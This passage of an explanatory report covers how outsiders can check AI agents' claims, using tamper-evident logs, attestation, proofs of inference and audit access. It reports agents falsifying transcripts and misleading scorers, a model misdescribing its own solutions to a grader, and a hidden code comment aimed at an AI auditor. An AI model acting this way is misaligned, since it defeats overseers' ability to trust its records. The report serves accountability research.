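Their experiments also show that an answer's text gives some indication of whether it is fabricated. They asked four small models 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. Without any checking, the answers were 75.8% accurate. Checking the longest 30% of answers raised accuracy to 87.6%, because fabrications tended to be wordy. Choosing answers to check by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about each successive word, raised it to 90.2%, so internal signals were only slightly better than text.

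The models also reported more confidence when they were fabricating, so their self-reports scored only 0.28 to 0.36 at detecting fabrication, where 0.5 is guessing. Mason and Anand rightly treat this as a warning against relying on self-reports. But a supervisor who knew about the pattern could reverse it and score between 0.64 and 0.72. That clue may not last, because a developer can train a model to sound more or less confident. Entropy should be harder to manipulate, though it misled the researchers about citations, where the models were more certain of invented references than of real ones.

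The argument is still a good guide to which claims an outsider should not take on trust, although it does not prove that no outsider can check them. Only the company serving the model can release its entropy figures, and many no longer do. Mason and Anand's other suggestion, to attach a checkable source to each claim, is more useful to customers. The approval reference would be such a source if the customer could look it up with someone other than the shop.

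An agent's actions can also show that its account of them is false. An automatic grader correctly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, though the flag seemed wrong when peralice read the model's descriptions of its own solutions. The code showed that the model had used slightly different numbers from the ones it described.

### Breaches and visible acts

These problems do little to weaken the evidence from an observed breach. If the live agent pays a tester £250 without approval, the shop has broken its limit, whatever the agent believed about the test and whichever model was running. A breach in a simulation is easier to dispute because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave badly when it realises that its actions have no real consequences. The shop can't make that argument about a payment that reached a real bank account.

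Outsiders can also still test claims about visible acts, such as the amount of a payment or the sending of an approval reference. Limits on such acts are easier to test, but useful limits often include something only the operator can see. Under the shop's proposed limit on refusals, for example, the customer knows that the agent rejected a claim for faulty goods, but only the shop's records could show whether an employee looked at the claim first.

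## Keeping records that an operator cannot quietly change

Only the shop's action record can show whether an employee approved a £250 refund, and the shop writes that record. If a customer complained, the shop could add a missing approval to its database in seconds, and an investigator who read the database a week later would see nothing wrong. Cryptography can make such changes detectable with little extra work. But it can't ensure that an entry was true when it was written, so it also matters who writes the record.

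### What an action record must contain

An investigator should be able to reconstruct from a single entry why the agent made a payment. For the £250 refund, the entry might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | The customer's messages and the order details the agent looked up |
| Agent version | Version 4.2, with identifiers for the model, system prompt and tool list |
| Authority | Refund policy 7, which requires approval above £200 |
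| Tool call | Pay £250 to the original card for order 81734 |
| Result | Payment accepted, with the payment provider's reference |
| Human approval | The employee's name, and the order and amount approved |
| Time | When the customer asked, the employee approved and the agent paid |

The approval field needs the most care. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the log contains only a click on a confirmation button in the agent's own chat window. The firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no approval for that recipient and attachment. Zhao counts this as a breach because the firm's policy requires an approval tied to exactly what the agent sends. Similarly, "approved by user 14" is weak evidence that someone approved a £250 refund,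 since that user might have approved a different one.

The entry also needs an identifier that appears in other companies' records, such as the payment provider's reference. One email in Zhao's example has no such identifier, and the firm has lost the authorisation server's log for that hour, so nobody can tell whether the email was a breach.

### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single character produces a very different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that have the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes.

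In a hash chain, the hash of each new entry also covers the hash before it:

new hash = H(previous hash, new entry)

If the shop changes entry 20,000, the hash for that entry changes, and so does every later hash. Anyone who saved the original last hash can see that it no longer matches. Deleting or swapping entries has the same effect.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes 500 attempts to tamper with short chained logs by editing, deleting, reordering or forging entries. The check detected all of them. But each hash also depended on a secret key, which the tamperer was assumed not to know. The shop would know its own key, so it could change an entry, recalculate every later hash and produce a chain that passes the check.

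A hash chain therefore protects outsiders only if someone outside the operator's organization has a copy of a recent hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise argues that logs kept within an operator's own systems may reveal tampering but still require outsiders to trust the operator.

The shop can solve this by publishing the latest hash, or sending it to the payment provider, every night. This hash is a commitment, a short fingerprint that lets others detect later changes to the record without revealing its contents. The shop could still rewrite the current day's entries before that night's commitment, so more frequent commitments leave less time for tampering.

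### Merkle trees and Certificate Transparency

Hash chains are inefficient for checking a single entry. To prove that the first of 50,000 refunds belongs to the chain, the shop would have to give the auditor all the later entries so that the auditor could recalculate the last hash. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter.

Suppose a record has eight entries. The shop hashes each entry, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes. It repeats this to get two hashes, and then one, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root, so publishing the root commits the shop to all eight entries.

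To check that entry 3 was in the record, an auditor gets the entry and three hashes from the shop: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three hashes in order, and compares the final result with the published root. If they match, entry 3 was in the record when the shop published the root. This is called an inclusion proof, and it doesn't require the auditor to read the other seven entries.

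Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a record of *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. For 50,000 refunds, that is 16 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 512 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a log of this kind built for agents that run on personal computers, and reports proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which is the expected 14 hashes.

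A consistency proof shows that the shop has only added to the record since an earlier commitment. If the auditor saved the root when the record had four entries and it now has eight, the shop supplies the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines it with the saved root and checks that the result matches the new root. If it does, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. When the old record doesn't fill exactly half of the new tree, the shop supplies a few more hashes, and the auditor uses them to recalculate both roots.

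This method already works in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that let browsers check a website's identity. An organisation that issues certificates could give a fraudster one for a bank's website, and the bank might never find out. With public logs, the bank can look for certificates it didn't request. Zhang says the system now protects billions of certificates.

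A dishonest log operator could still show different versions of a log to different people. Certificate Transparency's designers wanted users to compare the roots they had received, but left the method for later work. *NovaFabric* (2026) applies a later solution to agents' records, in which several independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it.

Major browsers reject certificates without proof of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to a fraudster, but an unlogged refund still reaches the customer's bank account. The payment provider could create a similar incentive to log refunds by rejecting any that arrive without proof of a log entry.

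### Sampling a record after the commitment

At the end of the month, the shop publishes the root of its record and the number of entries, 50,000. An auditor chooses 3,000 entries at random, and the shop has to provide each entry along with its inclusion proof.

The shop must commit to its entries before the auditor chooses which to check. If the auditor chose first, the shop would need to alter only those 3,000. When it commits, the shop doesn't know which entries the auditor will choose, and afterwards it can't alter any entry without failing the proof. The auditor should treat any entry the shop fails to supply as a failed check, because otherwise the shop could claim to have lost the incriminating ones.

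If the record contains *b* breaches and the auditor opens a share *f* of the entries, the probability of finding at least one breach is approximately:

1 − (1 − f)^b

Here the auditor opens 6% of the entries, so there is a 94% chance of missing any particular breach. If there are 50 breaches, the chance of missing all of them is 0.94^50, or about 4.5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

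| Breaches among 50,000 entries | Chance of finding one in 3,000 random entries | Random entries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Almost 100% | About 300 |
| 50 | 95% | About 2,900 |
| 5 | 27% | About 22,500 |
| 1 | 6% | 47,500 |

An outside tester would also need about 3,000 cases to detect a breach rate of 1 in 1,000. But an auditor reading the records doesn't have to buy and return anything, and the agent can't behave better for the audit because it has already acted. Reading 3,000 entries at two minutes each would take 100 hours.

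Random sampling remains a poor way to find a handful of breaches. A better way is to get a list of all refunds above £200 from the payment provider and ask the shop for the matching entries. In the running example this means at most 2,000 entries, fewer than in the random sample. This comparison would reveal every refund above £200 that the shop had recorded without an approval or had not recorded at all. Split refunds would need a separate check that adds up the refunds on each order.

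### Missing and false entries

An inclusion proof shows that an entry has not changed since the commitment, but not that the entry was true or that the record was complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident records of agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Hearsay* using a harness, the software that runs an agent, passes on its tool calls and usually writes its record. They added a hash chain to the record and made the harness falsify it in 28 runs. In half of them the harness left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

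Entries can also go missing without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs in one set of experiments. It had rejected some of the model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections, and nothing in the files showed that anything was missing. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They used a language model to read the code, and another company's model gave the same verdict on 15 of the 16 frameworks.

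Careful reading helps only a little in detecting altered records. Twenty people examined records from these experiments, with three people reading each record. By majority vote, they flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. One of the language models did somewhat better, flagging 49% and 5%.

Zhao proves that better software for reading the record cannot solve this. The proof compares two versions of the same month. In the first, the agent makes three large refunds, all with approval. In the second, it also makes a fourth without approval and leaves it out of the record. The two records are identical, so no method that reads only the record can tell which version happened. A method that never gives a wrong answer therefore has to answer "undecidable" in both versions when checking whether every large refund was approved.

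The £200 limit is therefore easier to refute than to confirm. One genuine payment above £200 refutes it, if the approval log is complete and contains no matching approval. To confirm the limit, someone other than the agent or the team that runs it must provide evidence that no large payment is missing from the records.

### Recording outside the agent's reach

Agents have already falsified their own records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026, examined the July attack on Hugging Face. It found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, so those transcripts misreported some of the agents' actions.

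All the falsifications METR found occurred in small and obvious tests. In these cases, the agents reasoned about misleading an automatic scorer and didn't mention misleading people. METR could not rule out subtler falsifications designed to be harder to find.

Most transcripts also lacked a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset. To estimate how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages that agents had sent one another and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. METR could make this estimate only because it had the messages as well as the transcripts.

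A hash chain would not have prevented these falsifications, since the entries were false from the start. The recorder has to run where the agent can't reach it and record what happens rather than what the agent reports. Some agents in METR's investigation found that they could edit logs in their own working environment, but those were not the authoritative copies.

Dai and colleagues tested an outside recorder that logged every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started, and every file it changed. They then compared this log with the harness's own record. Anything that appeared only in the outside log was an omission from the harness's record, and anything that appeared only in the harness's record was an addition or a rewrite.

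In a test where the researchers fixed the rules before collecting any records, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for additions and rewrites raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, 37 of 115 unaltered records set off an alarm until the researchers added more exceptions to their rules. The recorder also doesn't capture the last tool's output when a run ends without the harness sending that output back to the model.

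An operator that controls the outside recorder could also rewrite the recorder's log. To check for this, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's copies of 708 exchanges, and all of them matched the log exactly.

The refund shop's payment provider could serve a similar purpose, because the shop can't edit the provider's records of its refunds. An auditor could check for payments missing from the shop's record and for entries with no matching payment. The provider doesn't see approvals, so these need a separate recorder. Zhao would accept an authorisation server run by another team in the same firm. This protects against a faulty agent, but a customer who distrusts the shop's management would want another company to keep the approvals.

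*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that every service an agent contacts should sign a receipt for what it received. The service encrypts the receipt and publishes it in a public log, so neither the agent nor its operator can forge or remove it. Figuera acknowledges that an action involving no participating service produces no receipt, that a service could collude with the operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. Also, only the agent's owner can decrypt the receipts. In the refund example the owner is the shop, so a customer or regulator would still need the shop's help to read them. Encrypting a second copy for an auditor would be a sensible change.

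### Traces without a remedy

A record that outsiders can check is of limited use to a customer who can't get a mistake corrected. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) recorded how clearly 63 public documents about agents described various safeguards. Of these documents, 46 were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

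| What the document described | Clearly | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of the agent's actions | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoints before consequential actions | 6 | 40 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery from a mistaken action | 2 | 38 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 |

The only clear description of how to contest an action came from work on contestable AI in general. Many documents mentioned human review or the ability to undo an action, but fewer explained when the review took place or which effects someone could reverse.

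These figures cover only what is public, and the systems may have undocumented safeguards. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents for their technical detail, and only one researcher coded them. Researchers also have little reason to describe an appeals process in a paper, since an experimental agent has no customers. The 17 other documents showed the same pattern, but they are a small sample. Nine clearly described traces, and one clearly described a way to contest an action. A "trace" could also be an ordinary debugging history, with no protection against later changes.

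Shi and DiFranzo recommend attaching complaints to an action identifier, so that an affected person can point to the right entry without seeing the whole record. The refund shop's approval reference could serve as the identifier, but the agent would also have to give a reference when it refused a claim, since customers who are refused are more likely to complain.

### Privacy and retention

Publishing a root doesn't directly reveal the personal details in the shop's record, but someone given the hash of a short, predictable entry could guess the entry and check the guess against the hash. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this. The shop can also encrypt the entries and disclose them one at a time, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes.

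Access should depend on what each person needs to know. A customer needs the entry about her own refund, while an auditor needs approvals and version numbers from many entries but rarely anyone's address. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can also be used for surveillance. The refund record, for example, would show how quickly each employee approves claims. This is useful for detecting careless approvals, but a manager could also use it to push staff to work faster.

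Keeping personal data indefinitely is hard to justify, but deleting it can destroy evidence. A Merkle tree partly solves this problem, because the shop can delete an entry's contents and keep its hash, which leaves the proofs for other entries intact. The shop could still delete only embarrassing entries, so it should follow a published schedule based on age, let the auditor take a sample before anything is deleted, and keep any entry under dispute.

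The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, subject to other law such as data protection. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a draft company compliance guide, lists the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

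These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Two technical standards for logging, one international and one European, were still awaiting final approval in September 2026.

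An ordinary shop's refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk categories, so the Act's logging duties would not apply to it. Even where they do apply, a customer who discovers a mistake after eight months might find that the log no longer exists. Zhao also notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. So an operator could apparently meet the requirement with a log that it alone writes and can later change.

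## Proving which program ran without publishing it

The refund shop could write in its action record that version 4.2 of the agent handled a claim when it had run a different version. Outsiders could check the entry if they had the program, but the shop and the model's developer want to keep the prompts, code and weights private. Cryptography and secure hardware offer ways to prove that a particular program produced a particular result without publishing the program.

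### Following a fixed procedure in secret

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) considers computers that make decisions people used to make, such as approving loans, granting visas and selecting taxpayers for audit. Publishing the rule for selecting taxpayers would help people evade audits. Instead of publishing the rule, an organisation can prove procedural regularity, which the researchers' blog post *accountable algorithms* (2016) defines as making decisions "under a pre-announced rule consistently applied in all cases".

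The organisation doesn't have to publish the rule to announce it. It can publish a commitment to the rule and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each decision. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a secret program *P* with the published hash *c*, an input *x* and a decision *y*, the statement is:

there is a program P such that H(P) = c and P(x) = y

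A customer who has *c*, *x* and *y* can check the proof without learning *P*. If every customer's proof uses the same *c*, the shop applied the same program to all of them.

The program could still be unfair. A shop that refused every claim from one postcode would have procedural regularity as long as it never made an exception. But the shop could not later pass off a fairer program to a court as the one it ran, because that program would have a different hash. The blog post therefore treats procedural regularity as a basis for investigating other questions, such as discrimination.

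### How attestation works

Attestation is a cheaper method that relies on secure hardware. Many processors can run a program in a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe how such an enclave can prove to a customer what it ran:

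1. The shop loads a program into the enclave, and the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. The program handles the customer's message and computes a hash of the message and its reply.
3. The hardware puts the measurement and this hash into a report, and signs it with a key that the shop cannot reach.
4. The customer's software checks the signature against a certificate from the hardware maker or cloud company.
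5. It then compares the measurement with an approved value, and the hash with the message and reply the customer has.

If the program is public and its build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces the same file, anyone can compute the approved value. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) also requires the operator to enter each release in a public log, so that the operator can't give different customers different values.

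A customer who accepts the report still has to trust several parties. The customer trusts the hardware maker, such as Intel or AMD, to have designed the isolation correctly and kept its signing keys secret. With Amazon's enclaves, which Jin and colleagues used, the customer trusts Amazon to measure the program and protect the keys. The customer also trusts the people who wrote and reviewed the program, the suppliers of the software that built it, and any outside service it calls.

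Security also depends on who can physically reach the machine. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) cites an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted signing keys from current hardware with equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can forge a report that a program ran when it did not. Imamura therefore recommends a neutral host, such as a large cloud company, over a machine in the operator's own building.

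An agent also has more parts than an ordinary program. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that measures an agent's code, its model and any add-ons to the model, and combines the results into one identity. Omega runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), so the customer must trust both companies. It isn't designed to protect against physical attacks or side channels, which are leaks through things like timing.

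Attestation doesn't show that the program's inputs were true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that secure hardware can confirm which website a program got its data from but not whether the data is correct. If the refund agent reads in the shop's database that a parcel never came back, attestation can't reveal whether the shop falsified the record.

### Proof that a safety filter ran

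Jin and colleagues apply attestation to the common claim that an operator's agent has a safety filter. A public wrapper program contains the filter and relays all messages to and from the private agent, along with any tool calls. The hardware measures the wrapper before the operator loads the agent into it as a secret input, so the measurement covers the filter but not the agent. The operator can therefore change the agent's prompts without publishing a new approved value.

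The researchers tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on GPT-5.1 and answering messages on Telegram. One filter used Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and the other was Loki, a fact-checking tool that searches the web. They simulated 210 attempts by an operator to change the filter's code, alter the signed report or substitute a different reply, and the checks caught all of them.

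Filtering and generating replies took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave than on an ordinary server. Producing a report added about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5 milliseconds. The enclave needed a server with much more memory, which cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 an hour for a small ordinary server. That is 18.5 times as much, but over a month it comes to about $138 instead of $7.50.

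A valid report shows that the filter's code ran before the reply went out. Jin and colleagues insist that it should not be advertised as proof of safety, and their test results support this. Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe messages and correctly passed 89% of the safe ones. A safe message was therefore only about 1.9 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (0.89 / 0.46), so even perfect proof that a message passed is weak evidence that it is safe.

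The evidence is even weaker if the operator is dishonest. Because the filter is public, the operator can privately test replies until it finds harmful ones that pass. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets false advice past its filter and then shows customers a valid proof. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might also bypass the filter. The researchers suggest allowing operators to load only prompts, not executable code.

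In the experiment, the filter's code ran in the enclave, but Llama Guard ran on an outside service. The report could show that the code called this service, but not which model the service used. A report about one reply also provides no evidence about replies sent by another copy of the agent with no filter.

### What a fingerprint of secret code leaves out

The filter's measurement is useful because anyone can read the filter's code. If the whole program is secret, outsiders have to take the approved measurement from the shop. A match then shows only that "something with this digest is running", as Imamura puts it. The shop could load a program that ignores the £200 limit and publish that program's measurement, and every check would succeed. This problem also affects large operators. *πCreds* (2026) notes that Apple publishes only part of the security-critical code for Private Cloud Compute,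 its secure system for cloud AI.

Imamura proposes having an automated auditor examine the secret code inside secure hardware. The method uses two public programs, a builder and an auditor, whose measurements anyone can check. The builder turns the secret source code *S* into the program the shop will run, which has the measurement *m*. The auditor runs a chosen set of tests on the same source code. Each produces a signed certificate:

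builder's certificate: H(S), m

auditor's certificate: H(S), test settings, verdict

The customer checks that both certificates contain the same H(S) and that the running agent's attestation contains *m*. If both checks pass, the running program came from source code that received this verdict. Nobody outside the shop has to see the code. The full design also checks that both programs used the same build settings.

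Imamura's small demonstration of the auditor uses a tool called Bandit to check Python scripts for common security flaws. Bandit can't check refund limits, which would require a formal proof or a reviewer that can understand the code. *πCreds* and *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) both use a language model as the reviewer.

A language model makes the auditor more flexible but easier to fool. The shop could hide a comment in its code telling the auditor to report no problems. *Agentic Witnessing* records such instructions in a signed transcript, but this helps only if someone who is allowed to see the transcript reads it. The auditor could also leak trade secrets in its report, which is one reason to restrict it to yes-or-no answers.

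The shop can also repeat the audit and publish only the best result. If the auditor misses a particular flaw in 20% of runs, independently each time, the chance that at least one of ten reports misses it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Imamura recommends that customers specify which audits they require, but with an unpredictable auditor they would also have to limit the number of attempts or require the shop to disclose every attempt.

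A clean verdict shows only that the program passed the auditor's test, such as running on a million random inputs without crashing. The certificate also may not cover software that the program loads while running, which the shop can replace without changing *m*. For the refund agent, this could include the system prompt and the rented model, so the shop would have to measure those separately.

The same approach can link test results to secret weights. In a variant Imamura sketches, the auditor runs a benchmark on a model and signs the score along with a hash of the weights. Customers could then check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. According to the workshop summary *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which version of a model is running is technically feasible with current methods.

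### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a hardware maker. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights and then proves that those weights produced a given reply.

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a server claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker can choose a random list of numbers *v* and test whether:

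A(Bv) = Cv

This takes far less work. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime number *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/p. The server has to commit to *C* before it knows *v*, or it could choose a wrong answer that passes. Practical systems use more elaborate tests based on the same principle, so that the checker doesn't need the weights. They use lookup tables for steps other than multiplication.

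These proofs need exact arithmetic, but language models usually run on floating-point numbers, which computers round after each step. If a computer rounds to three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order of addition varies with the hardware and the number of requests the server handles at once. Proof systems avoid this problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

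Until recently, proving a run of even a small model took minutes. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof for GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, took about 526 seconds on ordinary processors for a text of 16 tokens (words or parts of words). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights.

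In November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a much faster prototype (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

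FlashProve still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as answering the request. It can't handle more than 1,024 tokens, and it doesn't cover the random choice of words that most services use. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* notes that Anthropic has not announced plans to use it in its products.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system that handles longer texts and random word choice. On one GPU, the system proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds, and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model's weights. At 50,000 requests a month, the refund shop would produce that many in less than two weeks.

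The whole-number versions also behave differently from the originals. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B produced a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions. By Solberg's account, FlashProve's version did so at 7% to 9% of positions. The replies aren't necessarily worse, and Sable's versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two benchmarks. But the shop would have to give customers the whole-number model's replies, because a proof about that model wouldn't cover replies from the original.

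In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this substitution by recording an ordinary floating-point run and proving that a random sample of its steps falls within the expected rounding error. The design also keeps system prompts secret. This matters for the refund agent because its full prompt includes the shop's private instructions, and a customer needs both the prompt and the reply to check a FlashProve proof. At Song's default settings, though, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Song's published proof for a small model (0.6 billion weights) took 450 seconds.

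### Re-running recorded inputs

An auditor with access to the model can instead rerun it on the recorded inputs and compare the new reply with the old one. This takes only about as much computation as the original run. But Song points out that it requires the weights, the full prompt and the seed (the number that determines the model's random choices), and customers have none of these. The developer could rerun the model, but that would do little to reassure a customer who suspects the developer of substituting a cheaper one.

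An honest re-run may not match the original because of floating-point rounding. Suppose rounding changes the chosen token at one position in a thousand. A 500-token reply would then have a 39% chance of differing somewhere (1 − 0.999^500), and one changed token can alter everything after it. A better comparison gives the model the recorded text up to each point and checks whether it could plausibly have chosen the next recorded token. Solberg describes a related method, TOPLOC, which compares fingerprints of the model's internal values and allows for small differences.

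If an auditor accepts small differences to allow for rounding, a dishonest provider may pass the audit with a slightly compressed model. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that their consistency in reproducing outputs varied by a factor of 5.8, so a tolerance that suits one model may be too strict or too loose for another.

When every exchange in a random sample passes, Zhou calculates an upper limit on the likely rate of deviation, using the same formula as for outside tests that find no failures. The limit doesn't cover deviations within the tolerance or exchanges missing from the record.

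Re-running an agent is harder than re-running a chatbot because the agent uses tools. The shop's order database may have changed since March, so the auditor has to supply the results it returned at the time and block any new payments. If the shop falsified those results, the re-run will reproduce the agent's decision exactly and won't reveal the falsification.

### The three methods applied to the refund agent

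The table assumes that the shop runs a public program in secure hardware to check every refund against the £200 limit. The attestation costs come from Jin and colleagues' experiment. The zero-knowledge proof costs assume FlashProve's speed and one 1,024-token model call per request, though a real agent would probably make several calls.

| Method | What it shows | What a customer trusts | Cost | What stays unknown |
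|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The public check ran before this refund | The hardware maker, the machine's host and the check's authors | 25–38% slower, and about $138 a month for a server | Whether an employee really considered the claim |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced this reply to this prompt | The cryptography and the checking software | About 130 GPU hours and 940 GB of proofs a month | Whether the order details were true and the payment matched the reply |
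| Re-running 3,000 exchanges | The recorded model could have produced the recorded replies | The auditor and the shop's record of inputs | About 6% of the monthly model bill | Small changes to the model, and anything missing from the record |

Attestation is the best choice for the £200 limit because the shop can enforce a limit on payments without proving anything about the language model. The public check could be a short program that adds up the refunds on an order and rejects any total above £200 unless an employee has signed an approval. Unlike Llama Guard, the program would apply an exact rule, so proof that it ran would be close to proof that the shop kept its limit.

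The check must also be the only way to send money. The shop could arrange this by having its payment provider verify the attestation and accept refund instructions only from the attested program. The model, the system prompt and the fraud rules could then stay secret and change every week without affecting the proof. But the shop could still give the agent an employee's signing key, and the check would then accept approvals that no employee had seen.

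## What investigators learn when they are let inside

An investigator inside the shop could ask an employee about approvals signed with her key, or notice that some were dated during her holidays, and so discover that the agent was signing them. What investigators can conclude depends on what the operator shows them and for how long. How much the public can rely on those conclusions also depends on who chose the investigators and who can edit their report.

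### Levels of access

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to send queries and read replies. They distinguished this black-box access from access to some of a model's internal workings, access to all of them, and access to material outside the model, such as documentation and internal test results. Applied to the refund agent, the levels look like this:

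| Access | What the investigator can use | What it can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Replies and payments | Roughly how often the agent breaches its limit in the kinds of cases tried | Why it does so |
| Partial internals | Word probabilities and some of the model's internal values | Whether the model shows signs of lying or of recognising a test | Whether those signs predict its behaviour |
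| Full model access | The weights, and freedom to alter a copy | Whether a particular change to the model removes a fault | Whether employees really review refunds |
| Documents and staff | Instructions, action records, internal tests and interviews | Whether an employee considered a refund, and who knew about a fault | Anything that nobody recorded or will admit |

An investigator may have the last kind of access without the others. Approval logs and interviews with employees would be far more useful than the model's weights for checking the £200 limit. To find out why the agent tells customers false things, the investigator would also need access to the model.

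### What extra access is worth

Developers resist giving auditors access to a model's internals, mainly to protect trade secrets and private data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) examines whether auditors could make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. The researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how deep the probe's access to the audited model went, how many queries it could use and how large it was, and looked for combinations that produced equally good audits.

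One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and measured the average error in the probe's estimates. With a reasonably large probe, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of visible outputs. The refund agent's breach rate is also an average of visible outcomes, so a tester estimating it should probably ask for more test claims before the model's weights.

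Access mattered much more in the second task, where the developer cheated by sometimes answering a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the final yes-or-no predictions scored 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it had. A score of 1 would mean that it always ranked a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped little beyond about 100 per model.

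The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A probe that used 3,000 labelled replies but no data from the model's internal layers scored 0.90 on average, slightly worse than one that used 100 replies and data from a single layer (0.92). Using 3,000 replies and the single layer together raised the score to 0.98. For most models, adding data from deeper layers helped little.

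These scores came from lies that the models had been instructed to tell. On kinds of lies that weren't in the training data, the average score with the most data and access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more training data often lowered the score. An investigator therefore couldn't assume that a lie detector trained this way would work on the refund agent's false claims about approvals.

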